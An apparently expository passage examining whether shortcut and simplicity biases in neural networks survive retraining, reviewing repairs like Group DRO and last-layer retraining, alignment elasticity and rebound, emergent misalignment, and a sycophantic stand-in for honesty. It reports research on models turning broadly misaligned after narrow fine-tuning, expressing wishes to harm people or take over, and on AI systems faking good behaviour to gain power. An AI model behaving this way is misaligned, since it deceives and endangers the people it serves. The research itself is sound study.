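The shared order in which networks learn is the best support for premise 4, though it doesn't show what they finally rely on.

A bias is structural if it comes from how people build a type of system, so that it reappears in each new one. It is unavoidable only if no possible change removes it. Researchers who change one element at a time to show that a bias is structural often also learn which change would weaken it. For example, whitening the images, which is only a data preparation step, weakened much of the early learning order.

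Such changes can worsen performance, as they did in Teney and colleagues' network without a frequency preference. The realistic aim is to replace an inductive bias that suits the task badly with one that suits it better. Who can do that depends on where the bias arises. A company that buys a hiring model can't change its architecture or pretraining, so it may be unable to avoid a bias in either that the developer could avoid.

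Even a bias that all compressing learners share can become negligible with enough data. In the hiring example, the cautious formula's prediction for former sailors is 12 points too low when the records contain 20 of them. With 2,000 and the same k, the prediction is 74.4, which is 0.6 points too low.

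## Retraining on more or better balanced data

Premise 5 is that retraining does not remove these biases. Suppose someone retrains the classifier of swans and bears to stop it from relying on colour. The classifier may still rely on colour, stop but start again after further training, or switch to another shortcut, such as snow in the background.

### What new data can and cannot change

The main argument for premise 5 comes from Bayes' rule. For a function f and training data D,

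P(f | D) ∝ P(D | f) × P(f)

or in words, posterior ∝ likelihood × prior. New data change the likelihood, which is the probability that f gives to the labels in the data. They leave the prior over functions alone, because that depends on the architecture and on how the weights start. So new data can't change the network's preference for simple functions.

Enough extra data will outweigh a prior that favours one rule over another, but only if the other rule predicts the labels better. Suppose a model can separate bears from swans by colour or by shape, the prior favours the colour rule by 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1, and each rule gives its own answer a probability of 99%. The shape rule gives a polar bear's correct label a probability of 99% and the colour rule gives it 1%, so each polar bear in the training set divides the odds by 99. After 151 polar bears, the shape rule is more probable. A million extra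 pictures of brown bears and white swans would leave the odds unchanged, because both rules predict their labels equally well.

Trained networks follow Bayes' rule only roughly, and more than two solutions are possible. A large network can keep the colour rule and memorise the polar bears in its training data as exceptions. It will then still get new polar bears wrong. Each added polar bear lengthens the list of exceptions and makes this hybrid more complex, so adding more should eventually help, but it may take far more than 151.

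### Ensembles and adversarial training

Shah and colleagues tested two standard methods for making networks more reliable that add no training examples. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. On data where all the features were equally complex slabs, a small training set limited each network to about 75% accuracy on new examples. Ensembles of five and ten networks improved on this by about 15% and 20%, because different networks relied on different slabs.

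The researchers then added a linear feature that was noise in half of the examples, which limits a network that relies on it to about 75% accuracy. The networks all relied on it and misclassified the same examples, so ensembles of three, five and ten stayed at 75%.

Adversarial training slightly alters each training input in whatever way raises the loss most, then trains the network on the altered version. On the images with a digit above a photograph, ordinary classifiers got almost every altered test image wrong, while adversarially trained ones got at least 98% right. But they still didn't use the photographs. The digits alone were evidently enough to classify nearly all the altered images, so training on those images didn't lead the networks to use the photographs as well.

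Another test gave the networks a reason to use the more complex slabs as well. Its data had ten slabs with five bands and ten with seven. A network that used only the five-band slabs could withstand alterations of up to 0.30, and one that used all twenty could withstand up to 0.62. When the alterations were no larger than 0.25, sufficiently wide networks learned to withstand them using only the five-band slabs. At 0.30 and above, training failed and the networks did no better than chance. The training data distinguished the two solutions, but gradient descent found neither, a kind of failure that the argument from Bayes' rule doesn't cover. Shah and colleagues don't conclude that gradient descent can never overcome the bias, and they offer their datasets as a test for new methods.

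### Giving the exceptions more weight

Many datasets contain some examples that contradict the shortcut. In Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird, 240 of the 4,795 training pictures show a bird against the wrong background, so ordinary training gives them only 5% of the weight.

One repair is to minimise the loss of whichever group does worst:

L = max over groups g of L_g

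Here a group is a combination of label and background, and L_g is the average loss within it. If waterbirds on land have the highest loss, training concentrates on them, however few there are. The best-known version is group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO). It changes how much each example counts but not what the network is trained to predict, so it is close to retraining on a better balanced dataset. A cruder method discards pictures until every group is the same size as the smallest.

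Both methods require someone to label the background of every training picture. Just Train Twice avoids this by training one network, treating the examples it gets wrong as the likely exceptions, and giving those more weight when training a second network.

All these methods need exceptions in the training data. If every picture had the expected background, the groups with the wrong background would be empty, and there would be no pictures in them to weight.

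### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked what a network has learned when it relies on a shortcut. They trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appeared on its usual background. In its worst group, the network classified only 38.4% of new pictures correctly. But when the researchers placed the birds on a plain grey background, it got 94% right, almost as many as a network trained on balanced backgrounds. The network could recognise the birds well, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

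One repair is to keep the rest of the network and train a new last layer on a small dataset in which all groups are equally common. On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy in the worst group from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above Group DRO. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, as expected when a network stops using a clue that is usually right.

Because pretraining may have taught the network about birds, the researchers also trained networks from scratch on images with a 0 or 1 above a harder picture. When the top digit predicted the label in every training image, the networks got 0% right in the worst group, where the top digit and the picture below it disagreed. A new linear readout was still good at telling 7s from 9s and coats from dresses in the lower picture, but not cars from trucks. When the top digit was misleading in 1% of the training images, the readout could classify all three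 kinds of picture almost as well as networks trained without the top digit.

This limits how far Shah and colleagues' finding about digits and photographs applies, because their data for it contained no exceptions. A few exceptions can be enough for a network to represent the complex feature, even if it still relies mainly on the simple one. But Shah and colleagues' networks ignored the slabs even when the linear feature was useless in a tenth of the examples.

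A new last layer can only use what the earlier layers represent. Kirichenko and colleagues tested last-layer retraining on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. A standard ResNet-50 followed the shape in 21.4% of its decisions. Training a new last layer on stylised pictures, which lack the original textures, raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such pictures from scratch raised it to 81.4%. Both substantially reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data and found that it could improve accuracy on the worst-performing group, but that the models remained susceptible to shortcuts.

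In the same comparison, one network's bias returned. Geirhos and colleagues found that training on a mixture of ordinary and stylised pictures raised a network's use of shape to 34.7%. When they then fine-tuned a network trained this way, using only ordinary pictures, its use of shape was 20.5%, no higher than that of a standard network. Texture predicts the label well in ordinary pictures, so relying on it no longer increased the network's errors. Yet the fine-tuned network did better than a standard one when researchers adapted it to another task, so it may have kept better features for shape but given them less weight.

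### Which results have held up

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, retested several repairs on ResNet-50 networks with ImageNet pretraining. It is a preprint by a single author, who declares extensive use of AI tools for the theory, code and experiments, so its numbers need independent confirmation. Where they overlap with those that Kirichenko and colleagues reported in 2022, most are similar. The table gives accuracy in the worst group, in per cent:

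| Training method | Waterbirds, 2022 | Waterbirds, 2026 | Blond hair, 2022 | Blond hair, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 74.9 | 74.1 | 46.9 | 44.8 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 86.3 | 88.9 | 87.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 80.6 | 81.1 | 49.8 |
| New last layer | 92.9 | 92.2 | 88.3 | 89.9 |

(The blond hair task uses the celebrity photographs in which gender is correlated with hair colour.)

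Group DRO and last-layer retraining still work well on these datasets, but Just Train Twice hardly helped with hair colour. One likely reason is that researchers used group labels to choose the settings behind the older scores, while Alavi used the same optimiser for every method and always took the network from the end of training.

The repairs were less successful on Spawrious, a benchmark in which location is correlated with the correct class. On one of its hard versions, accuracy in the worst group rose from 34.1% with ordinary training to only 40.2% with Group DRO and 44.1% with last-layer retraining.

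Last-layer retraining also did poorly when Alavi trained networks from scratch. The networks had to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four artificial shortcuts: a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating. Each shortcut matched the label 95% of the time, so a majority vote among the four would be right in about 99% of pictures, and the network could classify most pictures correctly without learning about the animals. Among the 8,000 training pictures, the expected number in which all four shortcuts mislead is only 0.05. Accuracy in the worst group was 43.6% with last-layer retraining and 34.4% with Group DRO.

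The evidence is thinner for language models. Kirichenko and colleagues tested BERT, a small language model from 2018, on two text tasks. The first was judging whether one sentence contradicts another, where words such as "no" and "never" are a shortcut. Group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group from 65.9% to 77.7%, and last-layer retraining raised it to 74.7%. The second was detecting toxic comments, where both methods raised worst-group accuracy from 55.6% to about 70%. *Peel, Don't Whack* also reports a sentence-comparison test, in which training on rewritten sentences raised accuracy from 59.0% to 64.7% on a set designed to expose shortcuts.

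These results provide little evidence about the large language models of 2026. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reports that researchers rarely compare repairs against similar methods, and that it is unclear how to remove shortcuts from models that are pretrained and then fine-tuned.

### When the bias moves

Most tests of these repairs involve only one shortcut. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars, a dataset with two. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The shortcuts are the background, which is a city or country scene, and an extra object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training set, each shortcut matches the car in 95% of pictures. Both match in 90.25%, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%, or about 20 pictures.

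Li and colleagues found that many existing repairs reduced reliance on one shortcut but increased reliance on another. In Alavi's retest, a repair called Just Train Twice removed the accuracy loss on pictures with the wrong background. But on pictures with the wrong object, accuracy was 16.4 points below the average for ordinary pictures, a wider gap than before the repair.

Alavi offers a simple explanation. In a linear model, each feature effectively casts a vote whose size depends on how strongly the model relies on it. Suppose the car's shape casts 2 votes, the background 4 and the object 3. A repair that makes the network ignore the background has these effects on the total for the correct answer:

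| What misleads | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| The background | 2 − 4 + 3 = 1 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| The object | 2 + 4 − 3 = 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Both | 2 − 4 − 3 = −5 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

The object still has 3 votes, but the network now gets pictures with a misleading object wrong because the repair stopped the background from outvoting the object. So lower accuracy on one group does not show that the network has come to rely more on the other shortcut.

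In this model, removing a shortcut can harm particular groups but never lowers the lowest total, which here rises from −5 to −1. Alavi tested the prediction on bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Training on copies with randomly replaced backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. But accuracy in the worst group rose from 66.5% to 93.4%, and it reached 98.2% when both shortcuts were varied in the training pictures. The changes also went in the predicted direction in a version of CLIP, a model that learns from pictures and their captions.

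Li and colleagues found a second shortcut in natural data. Many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, apparently the name of a carton factory or a contact person. When they put a similar watermark on all the test pictures, a ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Training on stylised pictures, which is meant to reduce reliance on texture, made the overall loss smaller but increased the rise on cartons to 52 points.

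Training on far more data reduced the problem but did not remove it. The overall accuracy of a version of CLIP trained on about two billion pictures fell by only 3.6 points, but its accuracy on cartons still rose by 16 points. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in its training data too. The additional web pictures had added more examples of the shortcut as well as any evidence against it.

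### Who has to name the shortcut

The most reliable repairs depend on someone knowing what the shortcut is:

| Repair | What people have to supply |
| --- | --- |
| Ensembles, adversarial training | Nothing about the shortcut |
| Just Train Twice | Group labels for the examples used in tuning |
| New last layer | Group labels for a small balanced dataset |
| Group DRO, discarding examples | Group labels for all the training examples |
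| Edited examples | The type of shortcut and a way to alter it |

No method could always work without such information. Alavi cites a proof by Lin and colleagues that two causal explanations can produce identical training data but imply that different features will remain reliable.

Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues (2024) point out in *Debiasify* that methods said to need no bias labels often use them for tuning, and usually assume there is only one bias. Their alternative clusters examples by their activity in an early layer, where simple features tend to be easiest to detect, then trains the network to treat the clusters within each class alike. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was about 2.5 points higher than Group DRO's. The method still assumes that shortcuts show up in early layers.

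Alavi tried to identify shortcuts by examining a network's mistakes. One AI model describes the pictures that the network gets wrong and those it confidently gets right, and another uses the differences to guess what the shortcut is. To test a guess, the method edits the suspected feature and checks whether the network's output changes. This correctly identified the background in Waterbirds and both shortcuts in UrbanCars. Given a ready-made set of edits to choose from, the method then reached 93.5% and 94.1% accuracy in the worst groups, better than Group DRO or last-layer retraining.

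Finding the shortcut was easier than producing good counterexamples. With edits made by an image generator instead of the ready-made ones, the scores fell to 80.0% and 72.0%. Between 57% and 86% of the accepted edits failed to change the background. The method did slightly worse than ordinary training on hair colour.

Bad counterexamples can also lower accuracy. In the bird photographs with watermarks, Alavi replaced some birds with birds of the other class but kept the old labels. When 5% of the training pictures were mislabelled this way and the edits covered only the background, accuracy in the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. The mislabelled pictures made the bird a less reliable guide to the label, so the network relied more on the watermark.

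Unknown shortcuts remain a problem for newer methods. *MiMu* (2025) targets several shortcuts at once in transformers, but it aims only to reduce their influence, and it notes that language models can pick up many kinds that nobody has listed. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of how language models learn from examples in a prompt, also treats how several shortcuts interact as an open problem.

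### Balanced data with harder and easier groups

Even data with equal groups and no obvious shortcut can produce unequal results. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, studied groups that differ in how hard they are to classify. They first trained a separate network on each group and measured the gap in accuracy on new examples. Then they trained one network on both groups together and compared the gaps:

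k = gap after joint training / gap after separate training

If k is above 1, joint training has made the gap larger than the difference in difficulty alone would explain.

In one experiment, a network was trained on an easy group of images, flowers and aquatic mammals, and a hard group, medium-sized mammals and carnivores. It had to give one label to flowers and one of the hard classes, and another label to the remaining two classes. The groups were the same size, and an image's group did not predict its label. The network learned the easy group faster but eventually classified every training image correctly. On new images it was still much worse at the hard group, and the gap was larger than after training on each group separately.

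Across 30 such tasks, k was 1.19 ± 0.12 for ResNet-18 and 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet, a much older and smaller network. LeNet's lower value doesn't make it a better choice, because the simpler networks had poor accuracy overall. For ResNet-18, k was highest early in training and fell close to 1 in wider networks, so the amplification is modest and depends on the design. Most of the gap was already present when each group had its own network.

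Bell and Sagun found larger practical consequences with photographs of faces. They trained a ResNet-18 to estimate age on equal numbers of pictures from each racial group, with the same mix of ages. The model did worst on people the dataset's annotators had labelled as black. The gap between this group and each of the others, with one exception, was wider than when they trained a separate model for each group. Joint training favoured people labelled as white. In a test on household objects, joint training also widened the gap between the poorest quarter of households and the others, but that result is less clear because the mix of objects differed between income groups.

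Bell and Sagun's experiments show that balanced data doesn't guarantee equal accuracy. They link this to simplicity bias only indirectly, because they measure difficulty by a network's accuracy rather than by the complexity of the function it has to learn. A dataset with no obvious shortcut may also contain a hidden one, which is how Wang and colleagues had earlier explained biased results from balanced data.

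Bell and Sagun narrowed the gaps by deliberately unbalancing the data. They added pictures of people labelled as black until there were about 1.6 times as many as in any other group. Showing the network the existing pictures of that group twice as often also helped, though less. Before taking either step, they had to measure accuracy for each group separately, because they couldn't tell from the balanced dataset which group the network would be least accurate on.

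## Fine-tuning a pretrained model

Developers usually correct a large language model's behaviour by fine-tuning it rather than training a new one from scratch. The features and tendencies it learned in pretraining therefore affect which corrections it learns easily and which ones last.

### Starting from learned features

If the weights θ stay close to their pretrained values θ₀, the network's output is approximately

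f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

According to *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026), a suitable penalty on distance from the pretrained weights θ₀ keeps the weights close enough to θ₀ for a fixed neural tangent kernel to describe fine-tuning. Without the penalty, the weights can move much further, but too strong a penalty can make the fine-tuned model worse.

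Where this approximation holds, the error in each mode shrinks at a rate set by its eigenvalue, as in the analysis of spectral bias, but the eigenvalues now come from a pretrained network instead of a random one. Suppose that in a network with random weights, colour has an eigenvalue of 1 and shape has one of 0.001. Pretraining on many kinds of animal might raise the eigenvalue for shape to 0.5. During fine-tuning, the network would then learn to use shape at half the speed it learns to use colour, instead of a thousandth of the speed. This is one way pretraining could make complex rules less difficult, as Marty and colleagues suggest.

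### Elasticity

Alignment training is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, but later fine-tuning can easily weaken its effects. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to "elasticity". An elastic model resists changes to its pretrained behaviour and, if fine-tuned further after alignment, quickly returns to that behaviour. The paper calls this return "rebound".

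Their explanation treats the model as a compressor of text. If a model gives a token (a word or word fragment) probability p, an ideal code stores that token in −log₂ p bits, so a lower loss means a shorter code. Ji and colleagues arrange the possible texts in a branching tree and assume that a larger model captures the tree to a greater depth. They also assume that the model compresses all its training data together. At each branch, its probability is then an average over the datasets, weighted by their sizes:

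p = (|D₁|p₁ + |D₂|p₂ + |D₃|p₃) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment dataset, and D₃ a still smaller dataset that disturbs the model. According to the theorem, as D₃ grows, compression of D₂ changes faster than compression of D₁ by a factor of order |D₁|/|D₂|. If D₁ is a million times larger than D₂, compression of D₂ changes about a million times as fast. Ji and colleagues interpret both changes as a loss of fit. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the stiffer spring, which corresponds to the larger dataset, stretches less.

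The size of the effect is more secure than its direction. Ji and colleagues' formula for normalised compression and the sentence explaining it have opposite signs. One can work out the direction from their own assumptions. Before D₃ arrives, the averaged probabilities minimise the total code length |D₁|L₁ + |D₂|L₂, where L₁ and L₂ are the average lengths for the two datasets. A small step away from a minimum hardly changes the total, so

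|D₁|ΔL₁ ≈ −|D₂|ΔL₂

This gives the factor |D₁|/|D₂| directly, but with a minus sign, so the fit to one dataset improves when the fit to the other gets worse. If D₃ contradicts the alignment data, the model fits the alignment data much worse and the pretraining data very slightly better, as elasticity requires. If D₃ resembles the alignment data, the opposite happens.

To measure resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and saved three successive versions of each. They then trained earlier versions on the responses of later ones, and vice versa. Training back towards the earlier version gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered general instructions, truthful answers and safe conversation. Losses ranged from 0.15 to 0.33, and the two directions differed by 0.0002 to 0.096. However, the two directions used different text, so the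 lower loss could be due to the earlier versions' responses being more predictable, and to that alone.

To measure rebound, researchers fine-tuned models on positive film reviews and then on negative ones. Models trained on a larger number of positive reviews wrote more positively at first, but lost this tendency faster when the negative reviews began. The decline then slowed. The same pattern appeared with safe and unsafe conversation, and when models learned from negative reviews first, so the effect isn't specific to good behaviour.

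Among models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, larger ones rebounded more strongly, as did versions of TinyLlama, a small language model, that had seen more pretraining data. This fits the spring analogy, but a better pretrained model may also learn any new dataset faster, including the negative reviews.

### Pretraining data after pretraining ends

The theorem's least realistic assumption is that the model compresses all the data together. In practice, pretraining ends before alignment begins. If fine-tuning uses only new data, the gradient comes entirely from those data, however large the earlier datasets were. Pretraining then influences the result only through the weights from which fine-tuning starts.

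Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured what happens to the pretraining fit in this situation. They pretrained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on single kinds of text, such as emails or mathematics. The loss on pretraining text rose steadily during fine-tuning. They fitted the rise with

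rise = A·D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

where D is the number of fine-tuning tokens, N the number of parameters, and p the share of pretraining text mixed into the fine-tuning data. The other symbols are constants for each kind of text. For the smallest model and 30 million tokens of scientific papers, the formula gives a rise of about 0.68 without any pretraining text and 0.22 with 1%. If the model had compressed everything together, those papers would have made up only 0.6% of its data and could hardly have affected its fit to the rest.

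Pretraining data therefore strongly influence the model only if some of them remain in the training mix, though 1% is enough to prevent much of the forgetting. For the largest model, the same formula gives a rise of only 0.11 without any pretraining text. Larger models keep more of what they learned in pretraining, which agrees with Ji and colleagues' results on model size but doesn't support their theorem.

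Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain rebound without assuming joint compression. They follow the probability q that a model's reply will be acceptable. Fine-tuning changes q through two terms, one that depends on the new data and one, the "rebound force", that depends on the model's current probabilities. In the simplest version of their formula, the rebound force is

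−q Σaᵢ² + (1 − q) Σbⱼ²

where aᵢ is the probability of each next token if the reply will turn out acceptable, and bⱼ the probability of each if it won't. Suppose q = 0.9 and the unacceptable replies are spread evenly over ten tokens. If all the acceptable replies begin with the same token, the force is −0.89. If they are also spread evenly over ten, it is −0.08. A model that has learned one stock reply should therefore lose it more easily than a model that has learned varied ones, and Huang and colleagues' experiments were consistent with this. If the new data match the model's present replies, the two terms cancel and nothing changes.

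This force pushes the model away from its current state, not specifically towards its pretrained one, which would explain why rebound also occurs when the order of the film reviews is reversed. Huang and colleagues also found that models relearned a lost behaviour faster than they had first learned it. So a model that seems to have returned to its pretrained behaviour still retains some effect of alignment, much as an image classifier kept better shape features after it went back to relying on texture.

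Differences in response length can make a model seem to reverse its behaviour rapidly. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), they accounted for most of the effect when a few examples of good behaviour seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately. With lengths equalised, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and correction.

### Which examples pull a model back

The pull towards pretraining may also differ from one training example to the next. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two aligned models on harmless instructions. They compared the fifth of the examples that produced the largest gradients, the fifth closest to the median, and a random fifth. For each resulting model they measured the KL divergence, a measure of how far its probabilities differ from another model's:

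| Model and examples | Divergence from pretrained model | Divergence from aligned model | Harmful requests that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Qwen, median gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama, largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama, random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| Llama, median gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

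Before fine-tuning, only 2.1% of the harmful requests succeeded with Qwen and 3.2% with Llama. Fine-tuning on the examples with the largest gradients left both models closest to their pretrained versions and furthest from their aligned ones. This agrees with elasticity. However, most of these examples were tasks with very short answers, and aligned models tend to write at length, so some of the movement may be a change in format.

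Bach and colleagues also checked whether the large gradients pointed from the aligned weights towards the pretrained ones. They found weak signs of this in the last layer and none in the middle layers. Their results are stronger evidence that gradient size predicts a loss of safety than that elasticity causes the loss.

### Narrow training, broad change

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can also change a model's behaviour far outside the dataset's subject. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and its answers to questions about unrelated subjects then included wishes to harm people or take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment.

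A model fine-tuned on insecure code can fit the training data in at least two ways. It can learn to write bad code but behave well otherwise, or it can learn to behave badly everywhere. If all the training examples are about code, both solutions fit equally well, just as either colour or shape can distinguish pictures of white swans from pictures of brown bears. The first solution needs an extra condition about when to behave badly. If the pretrained model already represents harmful behaviour in general, the second may be the simpler change.

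*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues compared the general and narrow solutions directly and found the general one much easier to reach, using measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues looked for narrower solutions by varying how the learning rate changed while a model trained on risky financial advice. No schedule gave substantially better behaviour on other subjects at an equal or lower training loss. This is consistent with the earlier finding, but changing the learning rate gives a model no information about how to behave on other subjects. Examples of good behaviour on those subjects would provide that information, because they would raise the loss of the general solution but not that of the narrow one.

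Replications suggest that the broad change is less common than the first reports implied. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models. To separate it from the ordinary effects of fine-tuning, they compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code. Only two of the 12, each with over 200 billion parameters, became more misaligned with both random seeds, and three others did so with one seed. *An Emergent Mirage* reports that the effect depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data.

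Models seem to learn a mostly narrow solution first, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that the general solution is easier. In the seven runs where Schreiber and Goldstein found broad misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure coding task by the last checkpoint before the misalignment became statistically significant. In five of those runs, stopping at that checkpoint kept at least 90% of the task.

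Alternatively, the broad change may begin early but be too weak to detect. Schreiber and Goldstein tested two models whose training had been stopped early, using prompts designed to draw out bad behaviour. DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than the version trained on secure code, but Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained version. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) similarly describes early stopping as removing the change in one model and only suppressing it in another.

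A change in disposition can also be hard to distinguish from a loss of ability. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight kinds of behaviour in eight open models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets. Several behaviours shifted, but the benchmark marks some models' results as doubtful because those models had also become less capable, which can itself lower their scores.

### Resistance depends on the direction

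Emergent misalignment is hard to reconcile with a simple version of elasticity, in which the size of the dataset determines how much a model changes. Schreiber and Goldstein used only 5,400 training examples, a negligible amount compared with the pretraining data, yet these changed some models' behaviour on many subjects.

Emergent misalignment may itself be a form of rebound, in which fine-tuning removes the effects of safety training and older behaviour from pretraining reappears. Zhang and colleagues found some broad misalignment even after training on the most upvoted answers from a chemistry forum, though the most downvoted ones caused more. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment, but they note that such models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

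However, some evidence suggests that misaligned models do not simply return to their pretrained behaviour. Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with their pretrained versions on 320 questions about harmful behaviour. Scores differed significantly in all seven pairs, and the correlation between paired scores averaged only 0.30. Pretraining therefore partly explains which questions draw misaligned answers, and the fine-tuning data must explain some of the rest.

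How easily fine-tuning changes a model therefore seems to depend on the kind of change as well as the amount of data. A few thousand examples can have a large effect if they strengthen something the model already represents, but a narrow exception to an existing pattern may take more training to learn and be easier to lose.

### A simpler stand-in for the intended values

If a general solution can displace a narrow one, a simple value might also displace the more complicated values that developers intend. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) argues that this could happen even if the training data describe the intended values perfectly. Suppose developers want a model to be honest, including when the truth is unwelcome. "Say what people like to hear" is a simpler rule that gives the same answers as honesty in most conversations. It makes some errors on the training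 data, but training could still favour it because it is simpler.

Their argument uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe. For n training examples, the posterior probability of a solution depends mainly on its free energy,

F = n × loss + λ ln n

and the solution with the lower F is the more probable one. Here λ is the local learning coefficient, which measures complexity by how precisely the weights must be set. In an ordinary statistical model it is half the number of parameters. In a neural network it can be much smaller, because many changes to the weights leave the output unchanged.

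Suppose the stand-in has an excess loss of 0.01 and λ = 10, while the intended solution has zero excess loss and λ = 60. The stand-in is more probable as long as 0.01n is less than 50 ln n, or until about 54,500 examples:

| Examples | F of the stand-in | F of the intended solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 79 | 414 |
| 10,000 | 192 | 553 |
| 54,500 | 654 | 654 |
| 100,000 | 1,115 | 691 |

The trade-off resembles the one between description length and accuracy, but here the penalty for complexity grows slowly with the amount of data. More data of the same kind help only if the stand-in makes errors on them. If raters rewarded some of those errors, as they reward typical text, the stand-in could even have the lower loss. The developers' problem would then come from their data rather than from a preference for simplicity.

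The formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner with plenty of data, but gradient descent may not choose the most probable solution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues in which transformers moved from a solution with a lower λ towards one with a higher λ during training. The simpler, lower-λ solution generalised and the complex one memorised the training data, so a developer would have wanted the simpler one. Nobody appears to have measured λ for honesty or for a plausible stand-in, and the values in the example are invented.

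### Simple in what sense?

People who argue that training favours simple but unintended goals often don't say how they measure simplicity. Carlsmith makes this objection in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power. He distinguishes the length of a program that does what the network does from the number of parameters the network uses to do it. A third usage calls a solution "simple" if it has a higher prior probability, which makes the claim that training favours simple solutions true by definition. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues avoid the objection by measuring simplicity with λ in their formula, but their claim that a stand-in for human values would be simpler still needs evidence that its λ would be lower.

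Carlsmith finds it plausible that training favours solutions with fewer parameters, since this frees parameters for other uses. But he doubts that a simpler goal saves many. If a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million parameters, or a millionth of the total. A capable model also has to understand honesty whether or not it values honesty, so the only extra parameters that matter are those needed to connect the existing concept to its goals. Even with 2⁵⁰ concepts, a 50-bit label is enough to pick out any one of them.

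Carlsmith also points out that if training favoured simplicity very strongly, a model might acquire the goal "maximise hydrogen" if that were the simplest long-term goal, even though nothing in its training concerned hydrogen. He is sceptical of such predictions, partly because they ignore the path that training takes.

A 50-bit difference in simplicity can matter even in a model with a trillion parameters. If each extra bit halves a solution's prior probability, as in the exponential bias of random networks, a goal that is 50 bits simpler is about 10¹⁵ times as probable beforehand. An excess loss of 0.01 per example on the simpler goal would cancel that advantage after about 3,500 examples.

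## Changing the network or the training objective

New data don't change a network's preference for simple functions, so developers who want to change it have to alter whatever causes it, which could be the form of the inputs, the activation function, the optimiser, the loss or the starting weights. Most of these changes alter the training paradigm, and premise 5 only covers retraining within a fixed paradigm, so their success wouldn't refute it. Success would show which parts of the paradigm produce the preference and whether developers can replace them.

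### Fourier features

A network can store a picture as a function that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns the colour at that point. To reproduce fine detail, this function must contain high frequencies. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues found that ordinary ReLU networks produce blurry pictures because of spectral bias (*Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, 2020).

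Their remedy changes only the inputs. It replaces each coordinate v, between 0 and 1, with a list of waves:

γ(v) = [cos(2πb₁v), sin(2πb₁v), …, cos(2πb_m v), sin(2πb_m v)]

Suppose the frequencies b are 1, 5 and 25. The neighbouring points 0 and 0.01 then become

γ(0) = [1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0]

γ(0.01) = [0.998, 0.063, 0.951, 0.309, 0, 1]

The first pair of numbers is nearly the same for both points, but the last pair is completely different. A function that varies slowly with these six numbers can therefore give the two points very different colours. In terms of the neural tangent kernel, correcting the output at one point now changes the output at its neighbour less, so errors that alternate quickly have larger eigenvalues than before.

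The frequencies have to suit the picture. Tancik and colleagues trained networks on 32 points from a one-dimensional signal and varied how much weight the faster waves received. Giving these waves more weight made the training loss fall faster, but the error on points in between was lowest at a middle setting. Above that setting, the networks overfitted. The Hat networks described earlier had a similar drawback.

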